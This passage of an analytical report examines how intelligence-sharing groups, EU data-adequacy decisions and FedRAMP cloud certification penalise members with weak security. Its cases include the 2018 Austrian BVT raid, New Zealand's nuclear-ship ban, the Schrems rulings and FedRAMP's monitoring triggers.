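On 28 February 2018 Austrian police raided the headquarters of the BVT, the country's domestic intelligence agency. Prosecutors were investigating alleged abuses of office, but a street-crime unit carried out the search. The Local reported that the unit's head was an official from the far-right Freedom Party, which controlled the interior ministry through its minister, Herbert Kickl, and had a cooperation pact with Vladimir Putin's party. A Vienna court later ruled some of the searches illegal because prosecutors had not tried other ways of getting the evidence.

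The fullest account of the search is a report that an opposition group filed with the Austrian Parliament. It quotes sworn witnesses at length but was written to damage the minister. Officers rang the bell and told the guards they had come for a meeting. Once inside, they threatened the guards with suspension until they gave up the master key, then let in 35 colleagues. The head of the BVT's legal unit begged the prosecutor to seal the seized data. A police officer offered to fetch boxes, tape and seals, but nobody accepted. The searchers' list for one office recorded a spindle of 21 discs, but the prosecutors' later inventory had 20.

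Some of the material belonged to other countries. According to a question in the Austrian Parliament, the police took a private hard disk from the computer department. A BVT official said it held messages from 2013 to 2017 from Neptune, the club's secret communications system. If that's right, partners' secrets had been on a private disk for some time before the police took it.

The raid also exposed a weakness in originator control, because any promise the BVT made to keep its partners' reports to itself didn't bind a prosecutor with a search order. Peter Gridling, the BVT's director, told a committee of inquiry in June 2019 that Austrian criminal procedure protected the professional secrets of lawyers and psychotherapists better than it protected foreign governments' classified information. His testimony is recorded in the Austrian Parliament's *Kommuniqué des Untersuchungsausschusses über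 die politische Einflussnahme auf das Bundesamt für Verfassungsschutz* (2019).

### Excluded, or absent by choice?

DW's *Vienna* (2018) reported that Kickl suspended Gridling two weeks after the raid, over data that the BVT had allegedly failed to delete. Gridling later returned to his post. Meanwhile, the partners were asking questions, and Kickl told parliament that he had learned on 26 June 2018 that suspension from the club "would be the last consequence" if Austria did not explain itself. That November, an Austrian newspaper published a document showing that the Finnish service did not want to share counter-intelligence information with the BVT.

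By April 2019 the BVT was not taking part in the club's working groups. Reuters' *UK, Dutch spy agencies curb intel flow to Austria over Russia ties* (2019) quoted Gridling as explaining that members were worried about a club memo leaked to an Austrian newspaper. He insisted that Austria was still a member. In the same story, the opposition politician Peter Pilz said that MI5, the British domestic service, and its Dutch counterpart had rejected cooperation with the BVT, mainly because of the Freedom Party's closeness to Moscow.

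Sources disagree about whether the BVT withdrew or its partners cut it off. *Austrian spies, cut off by European colleagues over 'Russian ties', missed info*, an anonymously reposted news item, says the BVT withdrew from the club on its own after the raid and other members withheld information for most of the following year. The blog post *Leaked report reveals security risks at the Austrian security service BVT* (2019) says the partners' distrust came first and led them to postpone Austria's participation in the working groups. Another parliamentary group's report to the Austrian Parliament says that some services stopped cooperating altogether. Gridling told the inquiry that any claim that the BVT had been excluded from the information flow was false, though he agreed that relations with partners had never been so difficult in his more than ten years as director.

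Most of these accounts are compatible. Austria kept its membership, stayed out of the working groups, and received less from some services and perhaps nothing from a few. The evidence that it withdrew voluntarily is thin, and Gridling had an obvious interest in playing down an exclusion, just as Pilz had in exaggerating one. But whether Austria withdrew or was excluded may not matter much, because a service that steps back after its partners have threatened suspension has hardly made a free choice. A quiet withdrawal also spares everyone a formal vote.

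### What the inspectors found

On 13 February 2019 an MI5-led team from the club's security group, Soteria, visited the BVT. The team included specialists from Switzerland, Germany and a Baltic country. The newspaper *Österreich* obtained their secret 25-page report and published it on 11 November.

*Leaked report reveals security risks at the Austrian security service BVT* summarises the findings. The BVT's only internal network was connected to the public internet and had no accreditation for classified information at any level. An intruder might therefore have reached other members' secrets too. Staff could take phones and laptops into areas where colleagues handled secret papers, and could visit countries with aggressive intelligence services without telling anyone. Upper-floor windows and fire doors opened without setting off an alarm. Two people watched about a hundred security cameras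 on two screens. One of the BVT's four antivirus programs came from a Russian company.

The BVT repeated its staff vetting every three years. This was a small internal decertification scheme, since an employee could in theory lose their clearance, but the inspectors noted that no one ever had.

These faults all seem to predate 2019. An unaccredited network and windows without alarms can easily go unfixed for years, and a one-day visit was enough to find them. The club had therefore probably been sending secrets to a weak member for a long time, and it inspected that member only after a political scandal raised concern. This is consistent with the prediction about poor detection.

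The BVT refused to let the inspectors into the areas where its investigators worked, saying that nobody handled club information there, and it withheld some documents. Soteria responded with what was effectively a corrective action plan. It asked for a second visit and wanted the BVT to disconnect its network from the internet and, until then, to circulate partners' sensitive documents only on paper.

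The leak itself did damage, because any newspaper reader could learn which weaknesses the security audit had found and try to exploit them.

### The repair

By June 2019 the BVT had set up an internal security unit, rewritten its rules and made yearly security training compulsory. It was also planning a network for classified information. Gridling told the Austrian Parliament that equipment shielded against electronic eavesdropping would cost about €30,000 per desk, excluding servers, and that the BVT's budget could not easily cover it. He attributed the reforms partly to the raid but especially to partners' concerns about sharing intelligence. His account is the best evidence in this case that withholding intelligence can improve a member's security.

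Austria's reform is ambiguous evidence of what pressure from partners can achieve. The government fell in May 2019 and Kickl left office, which removed the partners' main political worry but did not improve the BVT's physical security. Then, on 2 November 2020, a gunman killed four people in Vienna. McKittrick reports in *Austrian intelligence service under pressure to reform* that the interior minister announced an overhaul two days later in response to the attack and the intelligence failures before it. The plan separated police work from intelligence, partly to keep partners' reports out of criminal cases. A new service, the DSN, replaced the BVT in December 2021. Both the partners' pressure and the attack pushed Austria towards reform, and nobody can say how far the reform would have gone with only one of them.

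No single date marks the return of trust. In 2022, more than four years after the raid, *After invasion of Ukraine, a reckoning on Russian influence in Austria*, a press report, found that some European agencies had reduced their links with Vienna or excluded it from some matters. In August 2024 American intelligence helped Austria stop a planned attack on Taylor Swift's concerts in Vienna, so Austria was receiving terrorism warnings by then. But sharing intelligence about Russian spies requires more trust, because a service will pass on a terrorism warning to almost anybody.

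The old problems also continued. Police arrested a former BVT officer in March 2024 on suspicion of spying for Russia. According to DW, investigators suspected him of handing over data from three former senior officials' phones in 2022, after the BVT had ceased to exist. Vindobona's *Court of Auditors Sounds the Alarm* describes a more recent audit, which found that administrative staff at the interior ministry had still not undergone standard background checks.

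### New Zealand and the nuclear ships

New Zealand lost access because of its policy on nuclear ships, not because of how it kept secrets. Its Labour government, elected in 1984, had promised to ban nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships. In February 1985 it turned away an American destroyer, the USS *Buchanan*, because the US Navy would neither confirm nor deny that its ships carried nuclear weapons.

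The United States stopped joint exercises with New Zealand and cut off much of the military intelligence it had been sending. In 1986 it also suspended its defence guarantee to New Zealand under the ANZUS treaty, the two countries' alliance with Australia. American officials feared that other allies would adopt similar bans, so they had a strong reason to make an example of New Zealand, which was small enough for the United States to manage without.

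The American cut in intelligence to New Zealand was far from complete. Australia and Britain went on sharing, and New Zealand's electronic eavesdropping agency stayed in the signals intelligence network it shared with them, the United States and Canada. Nicky Hager's 1996 book *Secret Power* describes how the agency kept working closely with the Americans throughout the quarrel and opened a new satellite interception station in 1989. The United States had good reason to continue this exchange, because it received intelligence as well as giving it.

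The United States took about 24 years to restore intelligence ties with New Zealand. New Zealand sent special forces to Afghanistan after 2001, relations warmed, and ties were fully restored in August 2009, according to a US diplomatic cable that WikiLeaks published in 2010. American warships did not return until 2016. The penalty failed to change New Zealand's behaviour, though it may have discouraged other countries from following its example. New Zealand wrote its nuclear ban into law in 1987 and has never repealed it. Its other partners gave it a decent alternative to the United States, and most of its voters liked the ban.

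### Warnings over Huawei

In 2019 American officials began telling allies that they would share less intelligence with countries that used equipment from Huawei, a Chinese company, in their new 5G phone networks. The US ambassador in Berlin gave Germany's economy minister this warning in a letter. Unlike the ship ban, the warning concerned security, since a supplier with access to a network might be able to spy on it. But a country could lose access to some intelligence just for buying the equipment, without anyone having to show that a secret had leaked.

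Despite American warnings that it could lose access to intelligence, Britain allowed Huawei a limited share of the less sensitive parts of its network in January 2020. There was no public sign that the Americans shared less intelligence afterwards. Six months later Britain reversed the decision and ordered operators to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027. Ministers attributed the reversal to new US export restrictions rather than the warnings. The restrictions had cut Huawei off from the chips it relied on, and British security officials no longer thought they could vouch for the replacements. Germany did not reach an agreement with its operators to remove Huawei from the core of their 5G networks until 2024.

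On the public record, the United States threatened two large partners, carried out neither threat, and got its way in Britain only after using a different kind of pressure. That fits the prediction about members a club depends on, since carrying out the threat against Britain would have meant giving up British signals intelligence. The threats may have mattered more in private than anyone admitted.

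The same dependence protects Washington from being cut off. Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a huge collection of American and British secrets in 2013, and a junior airman posted classified documents online a decade later. Both losses were worse than any known leak from Vienna, but no ally is known to have stopped sharing intelligence with the United States over either.

### The pauses of 2025

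In early March 2025, days after the American and Ukrainian presidents argued publicly at the White House, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine and froze military aid. Bruno Kahl, then head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, told DW that European agencies were working to keep Kyiv "as informed as possible". The agencies could replace only part of what the Americans supplied. On 11 March Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and Washington lifted the pause.

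Excluding Ukraine for a week achieved its purpose, unlike New Zealand's 24-year exclusion. Ukraine was at war, had no good substitute for the intelligence, and was losing weapons deliveries as well. But it hadn't mishandled any secrets, so it could not have avoided the pause by guarding them better.

Later that year, the United States itself came under pressure from its partners. In October 2025, the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services told the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that they had become more careful about what they shared with the United States, citing the risk of political interference and concerns about human rights. In November, CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing information about suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean because it did not want to be part of US strikes it considered illegal. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the story false.

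Both countries reportedly used their power as originator to limit only particular reports. Neither stopped sharing in general, and neither was in a position to. A small member that can't expel a large one can still withhold the item it is worried about, with little harm to the rest of the relationship.

| Case | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, from 2018 | Exposure of partners' data, a leaked memo and distrust of ministers | Working groups; some partners' reports | Club membership; some sharing | Over four years with some partners |
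| New Zealand, from 1985 | A ban on nuclear ships | Much US military intelligence; exercises | Signals intelligence; sharing by Australia and Britain | About 24 years |
| Huawei warnings, from 2019 | Choice of network equipment | Nothing publicly known | Sharing with Britain and Germany | Threat only |
| Ukraine, March 2025 | Pressure to negotiate | US intelligence support | European sharing | About a week |
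| Dutch limits on the US, 2025 | Fear of political misuse; human rights | Selected reports | General cooperation | Unclear |
| British limits on the US, 2025 (reported; US denial) | Doubts that US strikes were legal | Reports on suspected drug boats | General cooperation | Unclear |

Austria is the only case in which a failure to protect secrets led to a loss of access, and politics was also involved. An ally would conclude from this record that staying on good terms with the supplier matters at least as much as good security.

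### Why the public record is skewed

These cases become public when someone wants them to. In Austria the sources were mostly opposition politicians, a minister defending his job and whoever gave the audit to a newspaper. If the BVT's network had been just as bad under a popular minister, the partners might have fixed it in a few private meetings without outsiders knowing. Successful warnings are the most likely to stay secret. The known cases therefore probably overstate how often politics is involved and understate how often a private warning is enough, though there is no way to tell by how much.

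The Soteria report is only a single case, but it is solid evidence that one group of services can inspect another's building, and that a service can belong to the club while falling far below any sensible baseline. It can't show how common such cases are. Neither can a count of leaked suspensions, because the ones that become public are probably a small and unrepresentative share.

Secrecy also weakens the penalty. A cloud provider that loses its certificate knows at once, but an intelligence service cannot see the reports its partners withhold. Austrians learned something from the Finnish document that they might otherwise never have found out. If a member doesn't notice that it is getting less, or can't tell which lapse it is being punished for, withholding protects the supplier's secrets but gives the member no reason to guard them better.

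## Court rulings and trade estimates: EU adequacy decisions

Intelligence services decide in private which partners to trust, so outsiders seldom learn why a partner lost access. The European Commission makes a similar decision about which countries to trust with personal data from the EU, but it publishes its reasons, and a private citizen can eventually get a court to overturn the decision. The EU Court of Justice has twice ended the United States' adequacy status, and the Commission later restored it both times.

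### Article 45 step by step

Article 45 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), usually called the GDPR, lists what the Commission must examine before it recognizes a country's data protection as adequate. These factors include the rule of law, privacy legislation, public authorities' access to personal data, and whether people can enforce their rights in court. The country must also have an independent authority that supervises data protection and can enforce the rules. An adequacy decision can cover a whole country or only some sectors.

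The Court of Justice set the baseline in 2015, when it held that a non-EU country's data protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The country need not copy EU law, but its own law has to work about as well in practice. A certifier can check much of this by reading public statutes, which is easier than checking the locks on a server room, but it is much harder to check what intelligence agencies do with the data.

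After adopting an adequacy decision, the Commission must monitor developments continuously and review the decision at least every four years. If protection falls short, the Commission "shall" repeal, amend or suspend the decision to the extent necessary. It normally needs the approval of member states' representatives, but in urgent cases it can act immediately. The Commission itself judges whether protection has become inadequate, and it can take its time, so withdrawal is not automatic despite the word "shall".

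A repeal is not retroactive, so transfers that companies made while the decision stood remain lawful. Under the regulation's preamble (available on EUR-Lex), later transfers should be prohibited unless the sender uses another safeguard or an exception applies. The Commission must also tell the country why it lost its status.

### Safe Harbor

The first American arrangement, Safe Harbor, began in 2000. Companies promised to follow a set of privacy principles, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, could pursue those that broke their promise. In 2013 Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that American intelligence was collecting data from large internet companies. The European Commission began a review of Safe Harbor, but the EU took no immediate legal action (Azoulai 2016, *Institutionalizing personal data protection in times of institutional distrust*). Max Schrems,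 an Austrian law student, complained to the Irish regulator about Facebook's transfers. The regulator rejected the complaint because it thought the Commission's adequacy decision bound it, and the Irish High Court referred the matter to the Court of Justice.

The European Court of Justice's *Schrems* ruling of 6 October 2015 struck down the whole decision. In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights, a separate court, later summarised the defects. Laws that give authorities generalised access to the content of communications compromise the essence of the right to private life. People had no legal means to see, correct or erase data about themselves. The decision had also denied national regulators the power to act on complaints like Schrems's. The Commission had never found that American law itself gave adequate protection, and had looked mainly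 at the principles that companies signed.

The judges allowed no transition period, so more than 4,000 companies lost their legal basis for transfers on the day of the ruling. Almost six weeks later, SCL's *The EU-US Safe Harbour Decision is Dead. Long Live its Successor?* (2015) still described serious questions about whether a company could lawfully send personal data to the United States at all. National regulators limited the disruption by holding off coordinated enforcement until the end of January 2016. Most firms switched to standard contracts. Hamburg's regulator later fined three that had been slow to switch, for a total of only €28,000.

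To regain its status, the United States made modest changes. Congress passed the Judicial Redress Act, which let Europeans sue American agencies over some misuses of their records. The State Department appointed an ombudsperson to look into complaints about surveillance, and intelligence officials gave written assurances. The Commission adopted the new arrangement, Privacy Shield, in July 2016, nine months after the ruling.

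### Privacy Shield

Schrems revised his complaint, and on 16 July 2020 the Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield too. The Court found that American surveillance law did not restrict collection to what was strictly necessary, and that Europeans could not enforce the law's limits in court. The ombudsperson did not provide an adequate remedy, because the official reported to the Secretary of State, had no special protection from dismissal and could not give the intelligence agencies binding orders. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) attributes both annulments to American surveillance practices that did not meet EU standards for privacy and redress.

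The ruling again took effect without notice. The judges considered keeping the decision in force for a while but refused, because the GDPR already allows some necessary transfers without an adequacy decision. A week later the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, confirmed that the more than 5,300 companies that had joined Privacy Shield would get no grace period.

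This time the United States went three years without the status. In October 2022 President Biden signed an executive order that limited surveillance to what was necessary and proportionate, and the Justice Department created a Data Protection Review Court whose decisions bind the intelligence agencies. Both measures addressed defects the judges had identified. The Commission then adopted the EU–US Data Privacy Framework in July 2023.

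Losing adequacy status therefore led the United States to offer more than it had before, though mostly through executive action. Schrems's campaign group, noyb, objects in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the review court sits inside the Justice Department and owes its independence to an order that a president can change at any moment. Congress amended the main surveillance law in 2024, but the domestic debate was about Americans' privacy rather than Europeans'. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) reports that those reforms dealt largely with the FBI's compliance.

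### Does the EU hold its own members to the same standard?

American officials have long complained that the EU does not hold its own members to the standard it applies to the United States. The EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and several members run large surveillance programmes. The United States can lose the right to receive personal data from the EU over surveillance that would not stop France from receiving data from Germany.

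Defenders of the rulings reply that European courts restrain European governments too. In October 2020, less than three months after the second Schrems ruling, the Court of Justice ruled against British, French and Belgian laws that made telecoms companies store or hand over everybody's data. The European Court of Human Rights found in *Big Brother Watch* that Britain's bulk interception had violated the right to privacy.

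This reply works better for the rules than for their enforcement. The Court of Justice can review a law that places duties on companies, but it largely cannot review an agency's tapping of a cable without their help. The human rights court accepted bulk interception in principle, provided there were proper safeguards. In April 2021, France's highest administrative court let much of the country's data retention continue because of the threat to national security. So the EU does judge its members, but it threatens only outsiders with exclusion. That probably makes it harder for an American politician to defend a change in surveillance law as something Europe is entitled to ask for.

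### The third framework under strain

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, to annul the 2023 decision. He also sits on the board of France's data-protection regulator, but he sued in a personal capacity (Allioui, 2025, *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*). He argued that the new review court was not independent and that American agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorisation.

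On 3 September 2025 the General Court rejected all of Philippe Latombe's claims. It accepted that the executive could remove the review court's judges only for cause, and that judicial review after bulk collection was enough. Latombe asked the Court of Justice to set the judgment aside (EUR-Lex, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025). The Court of Justice had not ruled by 19 November 2026 (Duball, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, 2026).

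The General Court assessed the framework as it stood in July 2023, and much has changed since. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US watchdog that checks whether intelligence agencies respect privacy, helps review the safeguards in Biden's order. In January 2025 the White House told the board's Democratic members to resign. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* describes how two refused and were dismissed. A judge ruled in May that the dismissals were unlawful, but an appeals court suspended that ruling in July. In November 2026, James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, was still urging the court to protect the board's independence.

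The board has five seats and, according to Lawfare, a legal news site, needs three members to begin investigations and issue reports. It has had only one member since the dismissals. Its staff still publish reports under a policy for periods without a quorum. PCLOB's *Events and Press* records that the remaining member, Beth Williams, met the EU's justice commissioner in July 2026 to discuss the board's role in the framework. The board also lacked a quorum for 20 months in 2017 and 2018, and the Commission left Privacy Shield in place throughout.

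The US Supreme Court created a larger problem on 29 June 2026, when it ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss FTC commissioners at will. The European Commission's 2023 decision, which refers to the FTC 259 times by noyb's count, had described them as removable only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, the European Data Protection Board's chair, Talus (2026), asked the Commission to assess closely whether the ruling affected the framework. Schrems wanted an orderly withdrawal.

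By November the Commission was still assessing the ruling. Louisa Klingvall, a Commission official, told a conference that it chiefly concerned the framework's commercial side, not government access to data. Her American counterpart saw no practical effect, because the FTC can still punish companies that break their promises. Both have a point about day-to-day enforcement, but Article 45 lists an independent supervisor as part of the baseline, and a supervisor whose members the president can remove at will isn't obviously independent.

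Schrems is preparing a new case on this ground. It could cover facts that Latombe's did not, because the Court of Justice held in 2015 that a court reviewing a decision's validity must also consider what has happened since the Commission adopted it.

### Who removes a member

The Commission appears never to have repealed or suspended an adequacy decision on its own initiative. After Snowden's leaks, it negotiated with Washington for nearly two years, until the Court of Justice intervened. In July 2018 the European Parliament called on the Commission to suspend Privacy Shield unless the United States complied fully by September. The Commission did not suspend it. In January 2024, more than three years after the GDPR's deadline, the Commission finished reviewing eleven older decisions, including those for Andorra and Uruguay, and kept them all in place. Its first review of the current US framework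 found that all the framework's elements were in place (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *First review of EU-US Data Privacy Framework*). The next evaluation is due in 2027 (Euronews, 2025).

The Commission has probably avoided repealing adequacy decisions because it would have to deal with the consequences. European companies rely on American cloud services, and the Commission also negotiates with Washington over trade. The lack of repeals doesn't show that every member meets the baseline, since the Court of Justice has twice found that the largest member, the United States, did not. Dvoretzky, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers*, think the Commission is unlikely to repeal the current US decision, but see at least a reasonable possibility that the Court will strike it down.

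Under the theory, a club would rarely exclude a member it depends on, and a single clear exclusion would be strong evidence against that prediction. The two Schrems rulings are such exclusions, although they concerned surveillance and legal redress, not poor protection against thieves. The prediction still stands for a certifier that weighs the consequences of exclusion, but not for judges whose task is to decide whether a decision is lawful. Giving courts the power to exclude members makes the threat more believable, even against the United States.

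Relying on courts also makes the threat of decertification slow and crude. Safe Harbor lasted more than two years after Snowden's first revelations, and Privacy Shield lasted four years despite defects that critics had pointed out from the start. Each ruling depended on one complainant who kept litigating. The judges could annul an adequacy decision but could not impose a smaller penalty first or agree on a plan to fix the defects, and the Commission then decided when to readmit the country.

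The Commission has had some success with milder pressure. In December 2018 it asked the United States to name a permanent Privacy Shield ombudsperson by the end of February, because an acting official had been filling the post. The White House named a candidate in January. The request was easy to meet, and Schrems's second case was already on its way to the judges, so the Commission's deadline may not have been the only reason for the nomination.

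### The British expiry date

Britain's adequacy status ends on a fixed date unless the Commission renews it. The first two decisions, one for general data and one for law enforcement, took effect in June 2021 and were to last four years, because the EU thought Britain might change its privacy law after leaving. Lewis Silkin's *EU Santa delivers expected, but still welcome, gift of adequacy this Christmas* (2025) notes that the British decisions are the only adequacy decisions with an end date.

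Britain's adequacy status has an expiry date, so it lapses unless the Commission makes a fresh assessment, obtains the regulators' opinion and wins the member states' approval. This means the status can end without any official having to propose withdrawing a friendly country's status. Other countries keep theirs if the Commission does nothing, so it can avoid a quarrel with them by waiting.

In 2025, while Parliament was changing British privacy law through the Data (Use and Access) Act, the Commission extended the old decisions by six months so that it could examine the new law. *Commission renews decisions to allow for the free and safe flow* (European Commission, 2025) announced the renewal on 19 December, eight days before the extended deadline. The new decisions run until 27 December 2031, with a review after four years. The regulators had supported the renewal, but the law firm Shepherd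 and Wedderburn reports that they also identified points for the Commission to clarify and monitor.

There is some evidence that the expiry date restrained Britain. Ministers repeatedly promised to preserve adequacy, and the Act left out several changes from an earlier bill that would have loosened companies' duties. But a new government had taken office between the two and might have dropped those changes anyway. The Commission also extended its own deadline, and the second term is two years longer than the first. An expiry date would soon stop restraining partners if the certifier readily extended it, though even an extension requires somebody to draft it and the member states to agree.

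### What a company can do without adequacy

A company that can't rely on an adequacy decision can usually sign standard contractual clauses, which are ready-made terms issued by the Commission. In them, the foreign recipient promises to protect the data and gives the people concerned enforceable rights. Dvoretzky and colleagues say that companies commonly keep these clauses in place while also belonging to the American framework. For such a company, an annulment need not interrupt any transfers. Klingvall also stressed that the Supreme Court's ruling does not affect the clauses, since they rely on other institutions for enforcement.

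But a contract between two companies cannot bind an intelligence agency. In the second Schrems ruling, the judges upheld the clauses but required the sender to check whether the recipient's national law allows it to keep its promises, and to stop sending data if it doesn't. The surveillance law that had led the court to strike down Privacy Shield therefore put transfers under the clauses at risk too. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta, Facebook's owner, €1.2 billion for sending data to the United States under such clauses, and ordered it to suspend the transfers. The European Commission adopted the new adequacy decision in July, before Meta had to comply.

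Using no fallback was also expensive. In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €290 million for sending drivers' data to the United States for more than two years without a proper safeguard. These were very large companies, however. Thousands of smaller firms used the clauses during the three years without Privacy Shield and heard nothing from a regulator. The outside option therefore works well for an ordinary company but is much less safe for one whose users' messages interest the intelligence agencies.

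The current framework had just over 3,700 participants in November 2026, according to Duball, well below the number in Privacy Shield when it ended. The comparison is rough because the current framework is about eight months younger than Privacy Shield was then. Still, a company that has seen two frameworks end overnight has less reason to pay for a third when it needs the contracts anyway. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, calls the current framework politically fragile even after the General Court upheld it.

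Exclusion from adequacy also penalizes the wrong party, because companies lose easy data transfers over surveillance laws that governments write. The companies can lobby to change those laws, but they cannot restore adequacy by handling their own data more carefully.

### What adequacy is worth

Ferracane, Hoekman, van der Marel and Santi (2023), in *Digital Trade, Data Protection and EU Adequacy Decisions*, estimated the effect on trade with a gravity model. Such models start from the observation that large, nearby economies trade more with each other. In the usual form, trade from country *i* to country *j* in year *t* is

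exp(*β*·*A*ᵢⱼₜ + exporter-year effect + importer-year effect + pair effect),

where *A* is 1 if adequacy covers the pair that year and 0 if it does not. The first two effects absorb anything that raises or lowers all of a country's trade in a given year, such as a recession. The third absorbs lasting features of the pair, such as distance or a common language. What remains, exp(*β*) − 1, is the percentage by which trade grew after admission beyond what the countries' other trade would suggest.

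EU adequacy decisions are estimated to increase digital trade by roughly 6 to 14 per cent. There are also signs that countries with adequacy decisions trade more with one another, largely because of the United States. Excluding the biggest member may therefore make membership less valuable for everyone else.

Countries outside the system can still trade under contractual clauses, so the estimate already accounts for the outside option. It corresponds to the theory's *b* − *w*, the yearly loss from exclusion, not the full value of data flows. That makes it unusually useful, but it may exaggerate the effect of adequacy, because countries may seek adequacy just when their digital trade with Europe is about to grow anyway. Losing adequacy also may not simply reverse the gain, because firms that already have contracts, customers and servers in place won't abandon them at once.

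McCann, Patel and Ruiz (2020), in *The Cost of Data Inadequacy*, estimated what British firms would spend on new contracts and advice without an EU adequacy decision. They interviewed lawyers, data-protection officers and business groups, estimated the cost for a firm of each size, and multiplied by the number of firms affected. The average ranged from about £3,000 for a micro-business to about £163,000 for a large company, and the total was £1 billion to £1.6 billion. The government later made a lower estimate of £190 million to £460 million in one-off contract costs, plus between £210 million and a little over £400 million a year in lost exports.

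Both estimates depend heavily on how many firms would complete the paperwork, which nobody knows. Even the highest is below 0.1 per cent of Britain's annual output. A threat of that size could plausibly deter a government from loosening a few record-keeping rules, but it would probably not persuade a large country to give up a surveillance programme it considers vital. Consistent with this, the United States responded with an executive order and a new review body but kept its programmes running.

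### Changes made to get in

Japan and South Korea both strengthened their rules before the Commission granted them adequacy decisions. Japan's independent privacy regulator, created in 2016, issued supplementary rules during the adequacy talks for companies that receive data from the EU. These binding rules widened the category of sensitive data and restricted the transfer of EU data to other countries. The Japanese government also set up a procedure for Europeans to complain about access to their data by police and security agencies. The EU and Japan recognised each other's systems on the same day in January 2019.

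South Korea had to change more, because earlier talks had stalled over its privacy commission's lack of independence and enforcement powers. A 2020 reform turned the commission into a central government agency that could investigate and punish companies. The commission then issued extra rules on transparency and onward transfers, and the EU granted South Korea an adequacy decision in December 2021.

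Both governments had reasons to act besides pleasing Brussels. The Korean reform, for example, also made it easier for companies to use data with the names removed, as Korean industry wanted. But the extra rules for European data in both countries have no obvious purpose other than securing an EU adequacy decision, so they are fairly good evidence that the offer of access worked.

The changes were also easy for Japan and South Korea to make. Japan could apply stricter rules to European data without rewriting its law for everyone else, and neither country had to dismantle an intelligence programme. The Commission could delay approval without disrupting any existing business, as it did with South Korea for years. It has not had that option with the United States since it first admitted American companies to an adequacy arrangement in 2000.

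## Audits and notices: FedRAMP

FedRAMP publishes its rules and deadlines and, since 2026, the names of some providers that break them. Auditors and journalists have examined how it applies those rules, so it is probably the best documented of the four clubs. In December 2024 it approved a Microsoft product even though its own reviewers could not tell how secure the product was. In July 2026 it threatened to revoke ten services' certificates because nobody had answered its emails.

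### One certificate for many agencies

Before FedRAMP began in 2011, each agency vetted cloud services for itself, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same federal requirements differently. Under FedRAMP, a provider documents how its service meets the baseline and hires an assessor to test it. FedRAMP reviews the results and lists the service on a public website, the Marketplace. Other agencies can then reuse the review.

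Even with a certificate, a service needs a separate authorization to operate from each agency that uses it. FedRAMP used to call its own approval an "authorization" too. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that FedRAMP switched to "certification" to end the confusion. The 2026 rules also replaced the Low, Moderate and High security levels with classes B, C and D, and added a class A for providers working towards a higher one.

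A provider can therefore lose access if FedRAMP revokes its certificate, which affects every agency, or if a single agency withdraws its own permission. *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs does not require vendors to already hold a certificate when it awards them a cloud contract. A provider without one can still win a contract there, though the department presumably checks a service's security before using it.

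The provider pays the assessor, and FedRAMP has tried to limit the resulting conflict of interest. Its 2026 rules bar it from accepting findings from assessors it has not recognised, whereas the older rules let an agency approve an unrecognised one. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in March 2026 that FedRAMP also encouraged assessors to tell it in confidence about problems they were unwilling to raise with their clients or put in an official report. People who had worked with the programme told ProPublica that these disclosures revealed problems the government might otherwise have missed. But an agency that reuses a review sees only the official report, which may be more favourable than the assessor's real opinion.

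The General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that houses FedRAMP, denies that the payment creates an inherent conflict for auditors who meet ethical and contractual standards. It says auditors should record problems as formal findings so that the provider can fix them.

### Monitoring under the older rules

The *Continuous Monitoring Playbook* (FedRAMP, 2025) describes how agencies should monitor a service after approving it. Each month the provider scans its systems for known flaws and uploads an inventory of its equipment and a list of the flaws it has not fixed. Every agency that uses the service is supposed to review this material and the assessor's yearly report for itself, even if another agency approved the service first.

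An agency that finds a problem can ask the provider to explain the cause and the remedy, demand a corrective action plan, suspend permission for the service, or revoke that permission and move the agency's data elsewhere. The playbook suggests a minimum response to various failures, and agencies can choose which of these failures to adopt as triggers.

| Failure | Lowest suggested response |
|---|---|
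| Five or more high-impact flaws left open for over 30 days | An explanation |
| Five or more high-impact flaws left open for over 60 days | Corrective action plan |
| Ten or more moderate flaws left open for over 120 days | Corrective action plan |
| Annual assessment delivered late | Corrective action plan |
| Security incident reported late | Corrective action plan |
| Known problems hidden, or scans manipulated to avoid a trigger | Corrective action plan |

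None of the suggested triggers leads straight to suspension. A provider that rigs its scans faces the same minimum response as one that delivers its annual assessment late, although rigged scans are much stronger evidence that a provider is careless or dishonest. An official can impose a harsher penalty at once for a severe failure, but can also just watch the provider more closely.

The steps also depend on agencies reading what providers send them. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) examined two cloud systems at each of four agencies: the Departments of State, Transportation and Veterans Affairs, and the Small Business Administration. The agencies had fully monitored only three of the eight systems. Most had a monitoring plan, but they did not always review the providers' reports. For three systems, the agreement with the provider did not consistently specify how the agency would measure performance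 or enforce the terms.

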